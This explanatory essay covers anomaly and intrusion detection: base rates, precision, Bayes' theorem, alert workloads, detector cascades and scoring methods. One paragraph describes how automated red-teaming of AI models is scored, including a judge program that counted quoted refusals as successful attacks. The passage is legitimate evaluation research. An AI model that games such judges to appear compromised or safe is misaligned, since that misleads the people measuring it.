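# Detecting rare, changing and disguised anomalies: why it is harder than ordinary classification

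## What an anomaly detector has to do that a classifier does not

Anomaly detection, also called outlier detection or novelty detection, is the task of finding events or records that depart from the normal behaviour of the system that produced them. Banks use it to find payment fraud, medical registries to find implausible records, and network operators to find break-ins. Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that these applications share little except that the events sought are few and differ from the rest. Much of the argument about why the task is hard comes from intrusion detection, the search for attacks in computer and network activity.

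### Classifying and scoring

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples. To build one that reads handwritten digits, a developer collects thousands of images of each digit and labels them. A learning algorithm adjusts a function until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The developer then tests the function on images held back from training. The test result predicts later performance as long as the training set has plenty of examples of every class, later images come from the same kind of source, and the people writing the digits are not trying to get them misread.

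The developer of an anomaly detector usually starts with a large record of normal activity and few or no examples of the anomalies it should detect. She uses that record to build a function *s* that gives each event *x* a score *s(x)*, which is higher the further *x* is from normal. She then picks a threshold *t*, and the detector raises an alarm whenever *s(x)* is greater than *t*.

Röchner and colleagues give a simple scoring rule of this kind. For each feature of an event, such as its duration or the number of files opened, the rule uses the range that holds the middle 90% of the training values. The score is the share of features that fall outside their ranges, so a session with four of its ten features out of range scores 0.4, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.3. The rule can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. If normal events form a ring when plotted on two features,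 an event in the empty centre has middling values on both and scores zero, although no normal event lies near it. Density models, which estimate how thickly normal events cluster around each point, can detect such events.

Anomaly detectors and many classifiers both compare a score with a threshold, but the scores measure different things. A spam classifier's score rises with a message's resemblance to known spam, while an anomaly score rises with an event's distance from normal and gives no information about what the event is.

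The developer of an ordinary classifier assumes that there are plenty of examples of every class, that future data will resemble the training data, and that nobody will alter inputs to fool the classifier. The developer of an anomaly detector can't rely on these assumptions, because anomalies are rare, users take up new software and attackers new methods, and a person who wants to avoid an alarm can shape an event to look normal. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of the data available for intrusion research, lists change and adversaries among the defining properties of that field. It adds that traffic also differs from one network to the next, so a detector built at one site may not suit another.

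### Counting the outcomes

If an online service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and 20 of them are harmful, the base rate, or the share of all events that are of the kind sought, is 0.002%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the sessions, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether a detector is useful. Evaluators have to count its successes and errors separately for harmful and harmless events.

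The table below does this for two detectors. The first is invented, with round numbers for a sample of 1,000 sessions. The second is a random forest (a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees) from *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026). The researchers trained it on a benchmark dataset and then ran it on labelled traffic in their own laboratory.

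| | Invented detector | Random forest in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarm (true positive) | 40 | 1 |
| Harmful, no alarm (false negative, or miss) | 10 | 104 |
| Harmless, alarm (false positive, or false alarm) | 95 | 0 |
| Harmless, no alarm (true negative) | 855 | 433 |
| Detection rate: share of harmful events that raise an alarm | 40/50 = 80% | 1/105 = 0.95% |
| False-alarm rate: share of harmless events that raise an alarm | 95/950 = 10% | 0/433 = 0% |
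| Precision: share of alarms that are correct | 40/135 = 30% | 1/1 = 100% |

Other authors call the detection rate the true positive rate or recall, and the false-alarm rate the false positive rate. No single one of these figures is enough to judge a detector. The random forest had perfect precision and a false-alarm rate of zero, yet it missed 104 of 105 attacks. The same model had performed strongly on held-out data from its own benchmark, but the laboratory network differed enough from that benchmark that the model raised almost no alarms.

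Unlike the other two rates, precision depends on how common harmful sessions are, because it is calculated from both harmful and harmless ones. One session in twenty is harmful in the invented sample, but only one in 50,000 is harmful at the online service, so the same detector would have far lower precision there.

Raising the threshold *t* never increases the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, so choosing *t* means trading missed anomalies against false alarms. In practice, the choice often depends on how much staff time is available. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google for which engineers first decide how many cases people should investigate each day, then set the threshold to yield roughly that number.

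### Rare, unusual and harmful

People who build detectors usually want to find harmful events, but they can measure only how far an event departs from normal. Harm, abnormality and rarity are separate properties, and every combination of them occurs, although builders often assume that harmful and abnormal events are the rare ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and unusual | An intruder copies an entire customer database at 3 a.m. | An administrator restores a database after a disk failure |
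| Rare but normal-looking | A thief with a clerk's password reads a few records an hour, as the clerk does | Accountants close the books once a year, on the expected day |
| Common but unusual | Millions of requests arrive at once to knock a website offline | Thousands of new visitors arrive after a television broadcast |
| Common and normal-looking | Spam reaches a mail server | Customers log in |

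An event can be both common and unusual, because "unusual" means a departure from past behaviour. A flood of identical requests, for example, departs from past behaviour however many requests it contains. Here, an anomaly is any event in the first or third row, regardless of column.

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning linked anomalies to harm by proposing that exploiting a computer's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal security breaches. Her model kept statistical profiles of what users and programs normally did on one machine and compared new activity with them. For example, someone guessing passwords produces an abnormal number of failed log-ins, and someone using another person's account may log in at odd hours or browse directories when the owner would have been editing files.

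The assumption can fail in two ways, each producing a different kind of error. The thief who reads records at the clerk's pace is harmful but looks normal. If harmful sessions have the same distribution of scores as harmless ones, then at every threshold the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, and the detector does no better than flagging sessions at random. Lowering the threshold enough to flag the thief's session also flags the clerk's sessions. Röchner and colleagues treat such deliberately hidden events, typical of fraud and network intrusion, as a separate kind of problem, in which each event appears normal in isolation and can often be detected only by comparing it with its near neighbours.

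The restored database shows the opposite failure, since it is harmless but plainly unusual. A better measure of unusualness would not help, because even a perfect anomaly detector would correctly flag it as unusual, and somebody would still have to find out that nothing was wrong.

Denning had a single computer in mind. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), Gates and Taylor objected that later researchers had applied her assumptions to networks almost unchanged. The objection is a strong one because one person's habits on one machine are fairly narrow, whereas a network link carries the traffic of many people and programs. That wider range of normal behaviour gives an attacker more ways to go unnoticed.

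### Describing the attack or describing the normal

The established alternative is signature detection, in which an expert describes a known attack in a rule and software checks every event against it. Suricata, a widely used open-source program for networks, uses such rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) names it as a common choice in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. An advantage of signatures is that each alarm comes with a reason, the exact condition that the event met.

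Momeni and colleagues give an example of its weakness. A reverse shell is a command that makes a compromised machine connect to an attacker and give them an interactive prompt. One form uses the same connection syntax as a harmless command that tests whether a network port is open, so a rule that matches this syntax flags both. An engineer can remove the false alarm by also requiring the characters ">&", which appear in the attack but not in the test. The rule then misses a different reverse shell that redirects its input and output with other characters. *DeepWeave* (2026) states more generally that the coverage of the rules limits the accuracy of any system that relies on them.

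The developer of an anomaly detector models normal activity rather than attacks and treats departures from it as suspect, so in principle she can catch an attack that nobody has yet described. She also avoids having to collect labelled attacks, which are scarce and expensive to obtain. But she needs a great deal of harmless traffic, as *DeepWeave* notes of Kitsune, a well-known detector of this type.

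### Sommer and Paxson's objection

By 2010 researchers had published extensively on learned anomaly detectors, but operators hardly used them. To explain why, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that finding attacks differs from tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as recommending products, recognising characters and filtering spam, in ways that more refined algorithms do not remove.

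Sommer and Paxson's central point is that learning algorithms generalise from examples, so they are better suited to finding events that resemble their training data than events that don't. A developer who has examples of normal activity only must treat everything that does not resemble them as suspect, which is safe only if the examples cover all normal activity. Sommer and Paxson concluded that such a detector needs a nearly perfect model of normality. At the service with a million sessions a day, a model that left out one legitimate habit found in 0.1% of sessions would produce 1,000 false alarms a day from that omission alone, compared with 20 harmful sessions.

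Spammers also adapt and disguise their messages, so the presence of an adversary cannot fully explain why anomaly detection is harder than spam filtering. A mail provider has huge numbers of both spam and legitimate messages, and the filter only has to decide which of these two known kinds a new message resembles more. Losing a legitimate message is serious, but letting through one piece of spam is a nuisance, so the provider can set a cautious threshold and accept that some spam will get through. In intrusion detection, both errors are serious, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single miss may be a damaging break-in.

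Even when a detector correctly reports a deviation, someone still has to work out what it means. A machine that sent forty times its usual volume of data overnight may be part of a theft, or it may be following a new backup schedule. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the distance between a statistical finding and its meaning for the operator. *Network Intrusion Datasets* describes this gap as a problem of explainability. That is part of it, since an analyst who knows which features produced the score can investigate faster, but the meaning also depends on local policy. A file-sharing program may be forbidden at a bank and ordinary at a university, and the traffic doesn't show which rule applies. Röchner and colleagues similarly observe that in anomaly detection generally, experts in each application usually decide what counts as normal data, noise or an anomaly, based on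 their purpose.

Sommer and Paxson asked researchers to pick a narrow target, state which attacks matter and what consequences errors have, and examine why a detector works on the data at hand. They did not reject machine learning, but they thought it better suited to finding variations of known attacks than wholly new ones, because for known attacks a developer can train on examples of the attack as well as on normal traffic.

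### How much of this still holds

Sommer and Paxson's remark about scarce deployment is out of date as a statement about machine learning in general. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 respondents in security operations use AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Four years earlier, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, had found such tools for security monitoring in only 10% of the centres they studied. The 79% and 10% figures are not directly comparable, because Crowley's category would include an analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log entry. His figures also do not separate out anomaly detectors, so they cannot show whether the remark still holds for them.

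The evidence on detectors that learn what is normal and flag everything else is indirect, but most of it suggests they are still rarely used. In late 2025, Momeni and colleagues still described rules as the predominant method in companies. In the centres that *Ruling the Unruly* describes, machine learning often sorts and ranks alerts after the rules have fired. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners in 17 organisations, cites earlier research that attributes low adoption to unreliable alarms and to models that staff cannot test adequately for high-security settings. *ConCap* (2025) reports that industry experts distrust the results claimed in research papers, and says this distrust is justified because the test data are often poor. The laboratory trial of the random forest is consistent with this evidence, since Suricata's rules did most of the useful detecting,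 but the trial was small and the random forest was an ordinary classifier.

Google's system is an example of a successful deployment, by its developers' account. Loose rules first discard most of the logged events, which number up to 250 billion a day. A learned model then scores the rest, and a handful of cases reach human investigators. The model is a classifier, and for each type of attack in the evaluation, its initial training set held 10,000 synthetic examples of the attack and 10,000 of harmless commands. It therefore detects attacks by their resemblance to known techniques, which Sommer and Paxson had thought the more promising use of learning.

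## Working out how many alarms will be false

Suppose the developer at the online service has built a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The service has 1,000,000 sessions a day, 20 of them harmful, and the detector raises an alarm on 18 of those 20. It also raises an alarm on 0.1% of the 999,980 harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Only 18 of the day's roughly 1,018 alarms are correct, so the precision is about 1.8%.

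Most people find that figure surprisingly low, because the detector is wrong about only one harmless session in a thousand. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. A test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging such a result without considering how rare the condition is.

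### Bayes' theorem and its odds form

Precision is the probability that a session is harmful, given that it raised an alarm. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. A session picked at random has probability *bd* of being harmful and raising an alarm, and probability (1 − *b*)*f* of being harmless and raising one. Bayes' theorem gives precision as the harmful share of all alarms:

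precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

For the service, *bd* is 0.000018 and (1 − *b*)*f* is about 0.001, which again gives 1.8%.

The same result is easier to work out by hand in odds, which compare the number of harmful sessions with the number of harmless ones. Before any alarm the odds are 20 to 999,980, or 1 to 49,999. After an alarm they are *bd* to (1 − *b*)*f*, which splits into two factors:

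odds after an alarm = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/*f*

The factor *d*/*f* is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a harmful session is to raise an alarm than a harmless one. Here it is 0.9/0.001 = 900. An alarm therefore moves the odds that a session is harmful from 1:49,999 to 900:49,999, or about 1:56.

This form separates the detector's performance from how common harmful sessions are where it runs. The invented detector in the earlier table has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so its likelihood ratio is 8. One session in twenty was harmful in that sample, so an alarm raised the odds of harm from 1:19 to 8:19, a precision of 30%. At the online service, the odds after an alarm would be 8:49,999. The detector would raise about 100,000 alarms a day, and 16 of them would be correct.

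For half of the alarms to be correct, the likelihood ratio has to be 49,999. With a detection rate of 90%, that requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.0018%, or 18 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. Better detection hardly helps. Catching all 20 harmful sessions at the old false-alarm rate would give a precision of 2.0%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 3.5%.

Only 2 of the 998,982 sessions that raise no alarm are harmful. Axelsson points out that with any plausible detector, a session that raises no alarm is almost certain to be harmless. But we learn little from the absence of an alarm, because a session picked at random is already 99.998% likely to be harmless.

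### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to an imagined computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that its machines write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) a day, that intruders make two attempts a day, and that each attempt affects ten records. The base rate is 20 records in a million. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

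Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share of correct alarms falls only to 58%. At 100 false alarms a day, at most 2 alarms in 102 would be correct, or about 2%, and Axelsson thought that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. An earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), misprints the 66% as "0.66%".

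Axelsson then compared this requirement with the few test results available. Several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors, had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although the anomaly detectors' figures came from a single study. Some others came close to meeting the requirement, among them the best signature-based system in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson doubted that this system would do as well on real networks. He suspected that the evaluators had varied the attacks between training and testing but had kept the background traffic much the same, so the test would have done little to show whether detectors could ignore new but harmless activity.

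Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and the number of intrusions is largely a guess. With ten times as many intrusions, precision at 100 false alarms a day would rise from 2% to 17%, so most alarms would still be false. His choice of what to count as one event affects the result more.

### Sessions, users and weeks

The false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 applies to "events" of ten records each. The installation produces 100,000 such events a day, so the officer sees one false alarm a day. If the same rate applied to single records, she would see ten. If each intrusion also raised an alarm on all ten of its records, 20 of the 30 alarms would be correct, and precision would still be 66%. But only two of the twelve incidents she had to check would be real, or 17%.

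Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue". He also noted that someone using a stolen account would probably affect many more than ten records, so his assumptions fit quick attacks better than slow ones.

The developer's 0.1% false-alarm rate at the online service applied to whole sessions. If she had measured it on single messages, and each session held 50 messages, a harmless session would have a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. The detector would then flag about 49,000 harmless sessions a day. Two detectors with the same published false-alarm rate can therefore create very different amounts of work if one rate is per message and the other is per session.

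A larger unit, such as a user instead of a session, can help because it lets the developer combine evidence. Suppose the service has 200,000 users with five sessions a day each, and four users are responsible for all 20 harmful sessions. The developer keeps the same detector but raises an alarm only when a user has at least two flagged sessions in a day. The table shows how the result depends on the distribution of harmful sessions and false alarms across users.

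| Circumstances | Harmful users flagged per day | Harmless users flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmful users; false alarms fall at random | 4 of 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Four harmful users; all 1,000 false alarms come from 200 users with an unusual habit | 4 of 4 | 200 | 2% |
| Twenty harmful users with one harmful session each; false alarms fall at random | 0.07 of 20, on average | 2 | 3% |

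If false alarms fall at random, only about one harmless user in 100,000 has two on the same day, so flagging users only after two alarms in a day raises precision from 1.8% to 67% without changing the detector. The gain disappears if the same harmless people set off the detector in every session. The rule also misses nearly all harmful users if each one misbehaves only once.

Counting flagged sessions over a week catches a user who runs one harmful session a day, which the daily rule would nearly always miss. But each user then has 35 sessions that could be flagged by chance, so a threshold of two flagged sessions produces about 116 false alarms a week, compared with 14 under the daily rule. A threshold of three reduces this to about one a week and still catches the daily offender, but not before the third day.

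Hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long it is best to wait before acting on a signal, and then a simpler approximation that a company could use. In simulations, the approximation performed better than several common policies, including "m-strike" rules like the two-session rule above.

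### What happened at one real centre

Organisations rarely publish their alarm records, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses those of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, together with its reports on confirmed break-ins. Over 578 days from December 2020, the centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts. The researchers could link 1,114 of them, about 0.01%, to successful attacks.

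The proportion of alerts that come from successful attacks also depends on what counts as one alert. Three successful attacks produced all 1,114 of these alerts, and one of the attacks produced 1,101. In that attack, an intruder took over a database server through an account with no password, then used it to scan other machines and try to log in to them. One series of 1,069 log-in attempts set off an alert for every attempt, but a scan of 250 machines set off only one. The other two attacks together produced 13 alerts, or about one in every 1.1 million. The total of 14.4 million alerts also depends on the counting method, because the software merges many scans by one attacker into a single alert. When the researchers expanded these into one alert for each machine scanned, the total rose to 49 million.

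Precision also depends on which alerts count as correct. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million by cause:

| Cause of the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Attack that succeeded | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger: the event matched the rule but had a legitimate explanation | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The precision of this log is about 0.01% if only successful break-ins count, at least 27% if failed attempts count too, and at least 76% if an alert is correct whenever the event fits the rule's description. Axelsson's figure of one or two attempted intrusions a day is ambiguous in the same way. This centre, which is far larger than the one he imagined, had about 6,800 alerts a day from failed attempts but only three successful attacks in 19 months.

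The same distinction explains the "99%" in the title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues. The figure is one lead analyst's estimate, from interviews with 21 practitioners in seven security operations centres. The researchers concluded that most of the alarms he counted as false were benign triggers and that his figure did not measure how well the tools worked. One interviewee described a customer who sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The Bayes calculation counts each of these as a false alarm because the sale is harmless, even though the rule worked as its author intended.

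Benign triggers tend to repeat, so analysts can lower a detector's false-alarm rate. In Yang and colleagues' data, three causes account for about 94% of these triggers: security tests by outside firms, failures of the logging software, and partner organisations' websites running on the centre's own machines. An analyst who finds such a cause can write an exception that removes many future alerts at once. Finding the causes was slow, however, because the researchers and two of the centre's analysts had to go through the alert categories one by one, and some of the legitimate scanners they traced were undocumented.

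Despite the large number of alerts, the centre's network monitor led to the discovery of only seven of the eleven successful attacks over the full four years of the study. Users or other sources reported the other four, which included a theft of data and a small phishing campaign from a stolen account.

### Adding a second detector

In a cascade, a second detector examines only what the first one flagged. Google's system, for example, applies loose rules and then a learned model. At the online service, the second detector would see 1,018 sessions a day instead of a million, so it could cost nearly a thousand times as much per session as a detector that examined every session, for the same total cost. Operators of AI services also use cascades to limit costs.

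Suppose the second stage has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first stage's. It passes on about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones, which raises precision from 1.8% to 62%. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives the same result, since 900 × 90 = 81,000 and odds of 81,000 to 49,999 correspond to a precision of 62%. The second stage also rejects about two correct alarms, lowering the overall detection rate from 90% to 81%.

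Independence here means that the second stage is no more likely to flag the first stage's false alarms than any other harmless session, which is often untrue. An administrator who restores a database at night moves a lot of data at an odd hour, and a second detector that also looks for unusual activity will probably flag her too. If the second stage also flags 30% of the first stage's false alarms, 300 remain each day and precision is about 5%. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.3 = 3 instead of 90. A developer who tested the second stage only on ordinary harmless sessions would have measured 1% and expected 10 false alarms a day. To measure the 30%, the developer needs to test it on sessions that the first stage wrongly flagged.

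Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, work through the same problem for automated attacks on AI models, where a program has to judge whether each attack succeeded. Their own test system had counted many refusals as successes, because the scoring program matched harmful phrases that the model had quoted while declining. They assume that such a program flags 90% of real successes and 30% of failures, and that 5% of attacks succeed. Precision is then 14%. Counting only the flagged attacks that an independent second judge also accepts raises precision to 57%, if that judge accepts 85% of real successes and 10% of failures. As the two judges' errors become more alike, the second judge's likelihood ratio falls towards 1, where its verdict adds no information.

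These figures are calculated from assumed rates, not measured, but the practical advice follows from the formula. Noumi and colleagues recommend a second stage that uses a different company's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. They count two prompts to the same model as one slower detector. For the administrator at night, a second stage that checked the planned maintenance calendar would work better than another measure of unusualness.

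Shared errors are less of a problem among harmful sessions. If the first stage catches mainly blatant cases, the second stage may recognise 17 or all 18 of them instead of 16. Ideally, the two stages would flag the same harmful sessions but different harmless ones.

The second stage can never recover a session that the first stage missed, which is a reason to set the first threshold low. If the first stage caught 98% of harmful sessions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same independent second stage would leave about 18 correct alarms and 100 false ones a day. The developer would catch between one and two more harmful sessions a day but would also get 90 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is.

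Developers also have to decide what happens when the second stage can't judge a session, for example because it runs out of time or can't read the session's format. Noumi and colleagues found that testing tools often record such cases as failed attacks. If the second stage at the online service couldn't judge a fifth of the harmful sessions it received and treated them as harmless, the number of correct alarms would fall from 16 to 13. Noumi and colleagues argue for a separate "unscoreable" result, which shows how many sessions the detector couldn't judge.

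### How many alarms people can review

At ten minutes per alarm, the 1,018 daily alarms from the first detector take 170 hours to review, a full day's work for 21 people. The independent cascade leaves 26 alarms, which one person can review in about four and a half hours. With the shared errors, 316 alarms remain, a day's work for seven people.

Few organisations have 21 people available to review alarms. SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) reports that a typical security operations centre has ten staff. If all ten did nothing but review alarms for eight hours a day, they could handle 480, leaving more than half of the service's 1,018 unread. If they picked alarms at random, false ones would take up most of their time. They would read only eight or nine of the 18 correct alarms, and the share of harmful sessions that reached a person would drop from 90% to about 42%.

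Published figures on workload vary too much to give a meaningful average. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had seven staff to handle 4,330 alerts a day, and they investigated 37% of them. That is about 230 investigations per person per day, or two minutes each in an eight-hour shift, so many must have been brief or partly automatic. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, but notes that reported volumes range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand and that no standard benchmark exists.

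One likely reason is that some organisations count every alert from every tool, while others count only what is left after software merges and filters them. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of alerts at the supercomputing centre, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. The companies that pay for such surveys may also profit from high numbers. Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon survey, sells AI tools for security operations. TandemTrace sponsored SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would need nearly 94 analysts and uses this to argue for AI assistance. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a person would examine every alert separately.

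There is less doubt that practitioners find false alarms a burden. In the small survey that Alahmadi and colleagues ran before their interviews, 14 of 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025) ranks false positives as the leading operational burden. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces alert fatigue, the loss of attention from reading too many alerts, to a conflict between rules written to miss as little as possible and the limited time people have to read the results. Analysts' caution also adds to the excess. One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts who monitor networks for paying customers are afraid not to report something, and so pass on quite a lot of alarms to be safe.

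Low precision can do harm even when there is time to read every alarm. Axelsson expected that a security officer who found most alarms to be false would learn to ignore them all. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to use, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

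The theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013 is the best-known case in which earlier false alarms may have led staff not to act on a real one. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, but we can't tell from one case whether earlier false alarms were the cause.

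In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 full-time analysts at a European centre whether each of six cases drawn from the centre's own alarms was a real security problem, and why. The analysts made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain correctly. The study covers one centre and few cases, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, an analyst who dismisses an alarm without knowing its cause is poorly placed to write an exception that stops it from recurring.

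### Missing what is rarely there

Reviewers may also overlook a harmful session because they so seldom see one. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a mammogram. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015) reports that people also decide more quickly that nothing is there when targets are rare.

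Later experiments found this low-prevalence effect with letters, road hazards, moving displays and medical images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it occurs even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people in the laboratory, and real-world rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The real-world rates can't be attributed to rarity alone, because a tumour or a hidden weapon may be hard to see however often it occurs.

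Researchers disagree about why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that people stop searching too early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects this explanation for moving displays and holds that an object needs to stand out more before people respond to it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets present 10% or 50% of the time and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

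The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and telling searchers how they had done, but it also led to more false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward.

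These miss rates may not carry over to security work, because reading a log differs from scanning a picture and an alarm directs the reviewer to a particular session. If they did, the relevant prevalence would be the detector's precision, because reviewers see only the sessions that raised an alarm. With the first detector alone, which has a precision of 1.8%, reviewers might dismiss 30% of the 18 correct alarms and find about 13 of the 20 harmful sessions. With the independent cascade, which has a precision of 62%, they might dismiss 7% of the 16 correct alarms and find about 15. Reviewers would therefore find more harmful sessions with the cascade, even though its detection rate is 81% and the first detector's is 90%.

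## Learning what is normal without examples of what is sought

A detector's error rates depend on its scoring function. The developer at the online service can build this function from past sessions alone, using any of several kinds of method, but each suits a certain kind of anomaly. When she chooses a method, she is therefore also guessing what the anomalies will be like, often without noticing.

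### Five kinds of score

The most direct approach is to estimate the probability density of normal sessions. The developer can fit a single Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions, using the mean and covariance of the training sessions. If the sessions form several groups, she can fit a mixture of Gaussians. A Parzen window estimate places a small bump on each training session and adds up the bumps. She picks a level ρ and treats a session as normal if its estimated density is above ρ. Statisticians call the region where the density exceeds ρ a level set.

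She might choose ρ so that the level set contains 95% of normal sessions. But Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many other regions also contain 95%. For a bell curve, one such region is everything except a thin slice around the average. The level set is the smallest such region, and a developer who chooses it assumes that anomalies fall where normal sessions are sparse.

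Nearest-neighbour methods score a session by its distance from, for example, the fifth-closest training session. Using the closest one would be risky, because a single harmful session hidden in the training data would make every repetition of it look normal. These methods assume that anomalies lie far from all normal sessions, and that a given distance is equally unusual everywhere. The second assumption often fails when some groups vary more than others. If clerks' sessions are nearly identical and engineers' sessions differ widely, an engineer's ordinary session may score higher than an intruder's session just outside the clerks' cluster. The choice of units also affects the score, because measuring duration in seconds instead of hours makes differences in duration count 3,600 times as much.

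A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal sessions without first estimating their density. It uses a similarity function that equals 1 for two identical sessions and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. It flags a new session as anomalous if a weighted sum of its similarities to certain training sessions is too low. The parameter ν controls the share of training sessions left outside the boundary, so setting it to 1% would lead to about 10,000 false alarms a day at the online service.

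A developer who uses this method assumes that anomalies lie outside the boundary. The boundary's shape depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance. If it falls slowly, the boundary may enclose the empty centre of a ring of normal sessions. If it falls very quickly, the boundary splits into separate regions around individual training sessions, and harmless new sessions fall outside them. Without labelled anomalies, it is hard to know which setting is best.

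An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a session from the rest. The algorithm picks a random feature and a random value within its range, then splits the training sessions in two at that value. It keeps splitting until each session is alone or the tree reaches a set depth, and it builds many such trees. Sessions that need few cuts on average get high anomaly scores. The method works best for anomalies with extreme values on individual features, because one or two cuts can isolate a session that is far longer than any other. A session in the empty centre of a ring of other sessions usually needs a cut on each of its four sides, so it gets a lower score.

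An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each session's features into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the features from them. The developer trains it on normal sessions and uses the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and rebuilt features, as the score. She assumes that anomalies break the regularities that make normal sessions compressible. If the amount of data sent usually rises in proportion to a session's length, the network can store one number for both, and it will poorly rebuild a long session that sent no data. But it may accurately rebuild a session that was ten times longer than any other and sent ten times as much data. A density or nearest-neighbour score would flag that session.

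### The reference distribution

For density methods, *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) puts the guess about anomalies in exact mathematical form. An ordinary density divides the share of sessions in a small region by the region's volume. The paper replaces the volume with the region's share under a reference distribution, µ, which the developer can choose. If *Q* is the distribution of the sessions she observes, then *h(x)* is how many times more common sessions near *x* are under *Q* than under µ. A session is anomalous if *h(x)* is at most the threshold ρ. When µ is uniform, meaning spread evenly over all possible feature values, this is the usual density rule.

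Finding the level set then becomes an ordinary classification problem. Suppose the developer generates artificial sessions from µ and mixes them with real ones, with ρ artificial sessions for each real one. The probability that a session at *x* is real is

P(real | *x*) = *h(x)* / (*h(x)* + ρ)

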